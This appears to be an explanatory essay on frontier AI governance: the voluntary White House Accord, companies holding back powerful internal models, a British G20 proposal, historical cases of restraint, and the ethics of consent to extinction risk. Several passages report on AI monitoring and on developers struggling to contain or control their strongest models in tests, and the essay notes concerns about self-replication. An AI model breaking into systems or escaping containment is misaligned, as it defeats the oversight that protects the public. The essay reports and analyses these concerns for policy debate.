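Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the chief executives made no private deal after agreeing in public. It doesn't explain the lack of a public rule, because companies may lobby together for a law that limits them all, and obeying such a law is not a conspiracy. Congress could also exempt a private deal from antitrust law. The antitrust obstacle thus remains because public control is weak, and a company that would rather not slow down can also use it as an excuse.

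### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the main rivals met with Trump, the only person who could have begun to set a common rule for them. Six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

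Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it reveals.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and oversees the repairs.

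On 3 December the White House set the first deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nothing else binds the companies to it, and a signatory that ignores it faces no fine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing models. Each company can therefore choose and pay the firm that inspects it. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow detailed accounting standards and can lose their licences. The signatories still have to write the standards for AI, in regular meetings with each other.

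Even strict audits would not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could train new models twice as fast next year and still keep every promise in the Accord, as long as its monitoring works, its team repairs the faults, its auditor agrees and its directors read the reports. This is why Gan predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. The audits could still prevent accidents, and they might provide some of the inspectors that a later law would need.

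Competition alone cannot explain such a mild result. The leaders of three rival developers had just endorsed a slowdown, and a speed limit for all of them would have removed the fear of falling behind domestic rivals. But the president did not want one, and Huang, who sells the chips, had never asked for one either. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Perhaps the most important prediction of the competition explanation is that developers would obey a common speed limit, but none has existed since, so nobody knows whether they would.

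### Strong models kept inside and a British proposal

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

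Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract the best staff and others copy them. He says rival companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

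On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

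Keeping a model internal is a sacrifice for a company, especially Anthropic, which depends on new models for its revenue. It is also the kind of restraint Musk described in September, in which the public gets less and research continues. An unreleased model can still help build the next one. According to a University of Cambridge paper cited by PYMNTS, the share of Anthropic's AI research that its systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. If companies hold back their best models but use them for research, the gap between what they have and what everyone else can see will grow. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

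Six days after that report, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

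Unlike the Accord, the proposal would bring China into the discussion. But the announced topics don't include a limit on the speed of AI development, and the G20 has no power to enforce what its members declare. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. That order avoids Britain restricting AI development alone, and it leaves Britain asking other countries for a commitment it has not yet written into its own law.

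### Two cases in which restraint worked

Biologists once voluntarily paused promising research. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

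No one is known to have violated the pause, but it lasted only about seven months, covered only some experiments and came before gene splicing was profitable. Researchers became less disciplined once the stakes rose. In early 1977, when several laboratories were competing to clone the insulin gene, researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA.

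The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which a large industry produced for refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The first signatories agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out, with a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

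| | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | CFCs, from 1987 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small community of laboratories | A few large producers, but users in every country | A handful of companies, nearly all in two countries |
| Profit at stake | Almost none yet | About 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer | Most of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Substitutes | Other experiments, then safer methods | New chemicals that the same companies could sell | Existing models, but nothing that replaces being first |
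| Checking compliance | Colleagues and published papers | Trade figures and measurements of the air | Chips and buildings are visible, training runs are not |
| Penalties | Disapproval, and loss of grants from 1976 | Trade restrictions | None for going too fast |

Frontier AI would be easier to regulate than CFCs in one respect, because a rule would at first need to cover only a few companies and the data centres they use. A rule for CFCs had to reach fridge factories all over the world.

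The greatest difference between CFCs and AI is profit. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain much the same company, and it expected to do well from selling the replacements. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that the benefits to Americans would be dozens of times the cost even if no other country took part, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. An American government that believed the higher extinction estimates might see AI the same way, but only if slowing down unilaterally would remove enough of the danger, which China's progress makes uncertain.

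Checking compliance is harder for AI than for CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. A training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's unannounced return to training shows how long an outsider might take to notice. Inspectors inside the companies could make compliance easier to check, which is the best argument for Amodei's evaluators.

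Penalties, the last row of the table, are what governments could change most easily. The ozone treaty had them because its negotiators chose to include them, and nothing about AI prevents a legislature from fining a company that exceeds a limit. The profits from AI would make such a law harder to pass, but they would also give companies more to lose from a fine.

These two cases are famous because they turned out well, which is also why people who write about restraint pick them. They also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The table lists new chemicals as substitutes for CFCs, but DuPont scaled back its search for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in earnest only in 1986. Someone filling in the table in 1985 might have written "none". Gene splicing proved less dangerous than its inventors had feared, so a few secret violations would probably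 have done no harm and might never have come to light.

A different choice of cases would suggest a gloomier conclusion. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other enough for either to go first. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but included no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon afterwards.

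## Whether anyone has consented to the risk

Continued AI development would be less puzzling if the people whose lives are at stake had agreed to the risk. Vox reported in 2023 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "confused and uneasy" about how much permission developers need before they change society irrevocably. Moral arguments about permission can't explain why funders pay, but they can help determine whether using AI or investing in it counts as agreeing to the risk.

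### When one person may put another at risk

Everybody puts other people at some risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Nobody thinks making toast is wrong, but it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, even if the gun doesn't go off and he never finds out.

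The size of the risk doesn't fully explain the difference. Suppose there are 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and someone picks one at random and fires it at a neighbour for fun. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000. With enough revolvers, the chance would be lower than the risk from toast, but firing would still be wrong.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross if she consents. He allows some crossings without consent if she is compensated afterwards, but only where asking first is impossible or very costly. He also excludes acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. For example, someone may think a neighbour lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm, but she would still spend a nervous month if a stranger told her he might break her arm and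 would pay her $2,000 if he did. Nozick concedes that he has no principled way to say how large a risk must be before it violates a right.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, doubts that people have a general right against risk. If they did, a man who threw a log onto a road would wrong everyone in the universe who could conceivably trip over it. She thinks Russian roulette is wrong because it imposes a high risk of harm and nothing in the circumstances justifies it. The level of risk depends on the gravity of the harm as well as its probability. In her essay *Imposing Risks*, she argues that it is permissible for her to turn on her stove even if this accidentally kills her neighbour, although she ought not to have caused the death.

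*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) defends a right not to be put at risk by others, which Thomson doubts we have. In McCarthy's view, every imposed risk infringes this right, but imposing it is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the person at risk. A pleasant Sunday drive can justify a one-in-a-million risk to somebody who lives near the road. Some risks are so high that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good can justify them.

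The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Delivery vans put a cyclist in some danger, for example, but they also bring her parcels. Hansson objects to weighing total risks against total benefits, because the people who bear the risks may not be the ones who benefit.

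If the higher extinction estimates are right, superintelligence clearly fails Nozick's test, since people fear it and nobody could compensate them. It probably fails Hansson's too, because a farmer in Malawi, for example, does not put anyone at OpenAI at risk of extinction in return, and nobody has promised her a share of the gains. It might pass Thomson's and McCarthy's tests if the benefit were large enough and developers could not get it more safely by waiting.

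### Express and tacit consent

A person can consent expressly, tacitly through her conduct, or through a representative. Philosophers also discuss hypothetical consent, which is what she would agree to if asked.

Doctors need express consent from their patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is fully informed when a competent patient has heard everything relevant, understands it and agrees voluntarily. A patient can refuse an operation even if many doctors recommend it.

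A few people have come close to expressly consenting to the risk from AI, though they cannot consent for anyone else. Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% and keep working on AI have accepted the danger to themselves. People who bought Anthropic's shares had a prospectus that warned of existential risks, but they were agreeing to risk only their money.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives his company may be risking.

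Developers would struggle to inform people properly, because they don't know how large the danger is. Patients sometimes join drug trials with unknown risks, but their doctors tell them the risks are unknown, and the patients can leave.

People can consent tacitly, through what they do. A diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it, because she knows what ordering means and could have left without owing anything. A chatbot subscriber, by contrast, accepts terms about prices and data, and nobody tells her that she is also agreeing to superintelligence. If she cancels, she still faces practically the same risk, as do the billions of people who have never used AI.

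Investors who deliberately buy AI shares have made a choice, but they cannot escape the danger by selling them. Savers whose pension funds hold AI shares they never chose have agreed to even less.

In the 18th century, David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who objects to superintelligence could not escape its risks even by moving to another country.

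Customers and investors may still share some responsibility for the risk, because their money helps pay for the work, but that doesn't mean they have consented to it. Similarly, someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle shares responsibility for the theft, but she hasn't given the thief permission to steal her own bicycle.

### What informed people would agree to

The legal philosopher Charles Fried thought people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death. For example, each person would accept some danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive. Nozick considers this workable but not entirely fair, since a child who dies in an accident has borne the risk without ever getting the benefit.

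Fried's bargain fits AI badly because only a handful of companies can impose this risk, and everyone else just bears it. People might still accept the risk in exchange for longer lives or greater wealth, but economists' estimates of the largest acceptable risk range from about 0.001% to 97%, so fully informed people would probably disagree about how much to accept.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases.

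Hypothetical consent also carries less weight when people can be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would presumably agree, but if she is awake, the surgeon has to ask her. It is feasible to ask very large numbers of people, as India did in its 2024 election, when nearly a billion were eligible to vote. When pollsters asked Americans about superhuman AI, only 16% wanted companies to go ahead under present conditions. Most respondents were not fully informed, but their answers make it hard to assume that they would consent.

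### Whether a legislature can consent for everyone

Representatives often accept risks for other people. A parliament that approves a nuclear power station accepts the danger on behalf of citizens who voted against it.

No legislature appears to have authorised the attempt to build superintelligence. Congress has subsidised chip factories, and California requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Both policies presuppose AI development, but neither legislature voted on whether companies may risk extinction. China's five-year plan comes somewhat closer to authorisation with its pledge to explore ways of developing general AI, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials responsible for it.

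In a free country, companies don't need permission to do what the law doesn't forbid. AI development is therefore legal, but that doesn't mean voters have accepted the danger. Developers would have a stronger claim to a mandate if Congress debated the Sanders bill at length and voted it down.

According to Häggström, democratic consent would require elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand it. The 2026 American midterms did not meet this standard, since very few voters named AI as their most important issue.

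Even a unanimous American vote would represent only about 4% of the world's population, and adding China would bring the share to roughly a fifth. Governments also put foreigners at risk in other ways, such as by keeping nuclear weapons, but the usual response has been to negotiate treaties. Few people would say the foreigners had consented.

A small group has taken a comparable gamble before. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, American physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the project was secret, so the public had no chance to object. Häggström points out that the physicists, in their 1946 report, still called further work on the question "highly desirable". He sees a parallel in the GPT-4 technical report, where OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather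 resources on its own, but added that more research was needed.

### The argument and its disputed steps

The case against developers can be set out in seven steps:

1. Building superintelligence carries a substantial risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. The harm would be total, because it would fall on everyone and nobody could undo it.
3. The people at risk cannot opt out.
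4. Nobody could compensate them afterwards.
5. The gains go first to other people, mainly the developers and their investors.
6. Nobody may impose a risk of this kind without consent, either from the people at risk or from representatives entitled to speak for them.
7. Neither has consented.

It follows that developers should not impose the risk.

People who doubt the danger reject step 1. Step 3 is hard to dispute as it applies to individuals, but voters could protect themselves together by electing governments that agree on a common rule.

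Step 4 is true of extinction, but developers could in principle pay people in advance. Nozick suggests this as the next best arrangement if nothing can make up for a death. By Jones's figures, a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. Paying that to every American would cost about $34 trillion, or 17 times Anthropic's value when its shares began trading. Free services and new medicines might count as part of the payment.

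On most moral views of risk, it matters that nobody could afterwards compensate the people harmed. According to Endörfer, requiring compensation is probably an important part of any fair compromise over very beneficial activities that sometimes harm people. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair.

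Step 5 depends on how the gains spread. Shareholders have profited already, but a cure for cancer could eventually help nearly everybody.

A careful developer could also argue that it lowers everyone's risk. If Anthropic's work makes the world safer than it would be with only its rivals, the company may not need people's permission. This argument depends on the disputed claim that Anthropic does not speed up the race. Several developers could also each believe this about themselves and still create a great danger together. Thomson gives the example of two people who each pour some poison into a lake. Neither dose would kill the fish alone, but together they are enough to, and both people are responsible.

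### Cars and power stations

The most serious objection to step 6 is that it seems to forbid modern life. If every person could veto every risk, one objector could stop a road or a power station. Häggström explains that Hansson concludes informed consent doesn't work for large projects. Almost nothing would get built if everyone had a veto, and it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent if they don't. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds that this objection seems fatal to any right against risk, unless somebody can say how large a risk must be to count.

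Häggström replies that developers still need collective consent through democratic decisions, which step 6 allows. Hansson's own test would also permit cars, because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it. It would permit superintelligence too, if governments first made sure that the risks and gains were shared fairly.

Cars also create many separate risks, whereas superintelligence creates one that everybody shares. Smith discusses an example of McCarthy's in which a man dumps a chemical into a river and exposes a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance of harm each. Suppose the harm is death. The average number of deaths is then one, whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent, there is a nearly two-in-three chance that somebody dies, but it is virtually certain that almost everyone will survive. If the million people share a single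 risk, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all die, and otherwise nobody does.

After separate accidents, survivors can compensate families, punish careless people and improve the technology, as they did by adding seat belts to cars. Nobody could do this after extinction. So permission to impose separate risks doesn't automatically cover a shared one. A person who cares only about her own survival might see no difference between the two kinds of risk, but most people also care about what happens to their children.

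The size of the risk matters as well. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is roughly 1% a year, about 70 times the risk of dying in a road accident.

### The dying and the unborn

Delay can also lead to deaths that nobody consented to. If superintelligence could save one in a hundred of the 170,000 people who die every day, it could prevent about 620,000 deaths for each year that it arrived sooner. A patient with a fatal disease could reasonably ask why healthy people should get to decide that she has to wait.

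One answer is that harming people is worse than failing to save them. Thomson holds that people have a claim against being harmed but no claim to be saved. This answer supports a ban less well, because a government that stops a willing rescuer does more than fail to help.

Nozick thinks society must sometimes compensate people it forbids from taking risks, such as a driver with epilepsy who might never have had an accident. But he thinks people living near a factory owe its owner nothing for forbidding him to use a very dangerous process. By that reasoning, AI developers have no right to compensation for a slowdown in AI development, though the patient might still deserve help.

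A fair procedure for deciding whether to launch superintelligence early would have to count the vote of a seriously ill patient, who would have a strong reason to vote for going ahead because it might lead to a cure in time to save her. But she would be accepting a risk for everyone else, whereas trying an untested drug would risk only her own life.

Future people cannot consent to anything, including a ban on AI development, so requiring their consent would make every long-term policy wrong. Small children cannot consent either, and parents decide for them according to the child's interests. Legislators could do the same for later generations, whose interests may favour a delay because extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Häggström considers arguments about distant generations an impractical detour when people alive now may be killed.

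### How governments could ask

Hansson also objects that informed consent leaves the public to accept or reject ready-made proposals. He wants people to help work out the alternatives. Citizens' assemblies allow this better than ordinary polls. Organisers choose members of the public by lottery, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members question experts, discuss the subject over several days and vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a larger random sample answers the same questions before and after discussion, so researchers can see how opinions change.

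Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens about abortion before changing its constitution. In 2017, 64% of the votes in the assembly were in favor of allowing abortion for any reason. A year later, 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum.

Assemblies and deliberative polls have also considered AI:

| Where and when | Who took part | Subject and result |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2019 | Two citizens' juries with 36 members in total | Accuracy or explanations? Most preferred accuracy in medicine, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring and criminal justice |
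| Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 2023 | About 1,500 people, in a deliberative poll that Meta ran with Stanford University | How should chatbots behave? Majorities accepted chatbots that use earlier conversations, if users know about it |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 citizens chosen by lottery | What should the European Union do about AI? The panel sent its recommendations to policymakers |

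The English juries' answers varied sensibly with how AI would be used, which suggests that ordinary people can weigh its costs and benefits when they have time. But none of the three groups had to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. A company that sponsors such an exercise can also choose a question that does not threaten its business.

A consent procedure for superintelligence could begin with assemblies in many countries, which would hear from developers, sceptics and seriously ill people. National legislatures could then vote on a specific permission, such as training models up to a stated level of capability under stated safeguards. Because the risks of successive models add up, each permission should expire before the next stage. A treaty would have to link the national decisions. Vox notes that countries agreed on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 in advance, whereas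 the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons came after people had used those weapons.

Reaching people outside the richest countries would be harder. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery, so worldwide selection is possible, but 100 people could only advise the other eight billion. In an interview quoted by Vox, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning asked why she should have more say about messages to extraterrestrials than a six-year-old Namibian girl. The same question applies to superintelligence, since the girl would lose as much as any American voter.

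Someone would also have to decide how much agreement is enough. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public support but gives no figure. A simple majority would let 51% of people accept a risk of death on behalf of the other 49%, while a two-thirds rule would let a minority block medicines for dying patients.

AI companies continue to train stronger models while people deliberate, whereas a surgeon waits for the patient's answer. If a worldwide process for seeking consent took five years, the companies might build superintelligence before it finished. Governments would therefore need to agree on a temporary common rule for what developers may do in the meantime before they could ask for consent to anything more.
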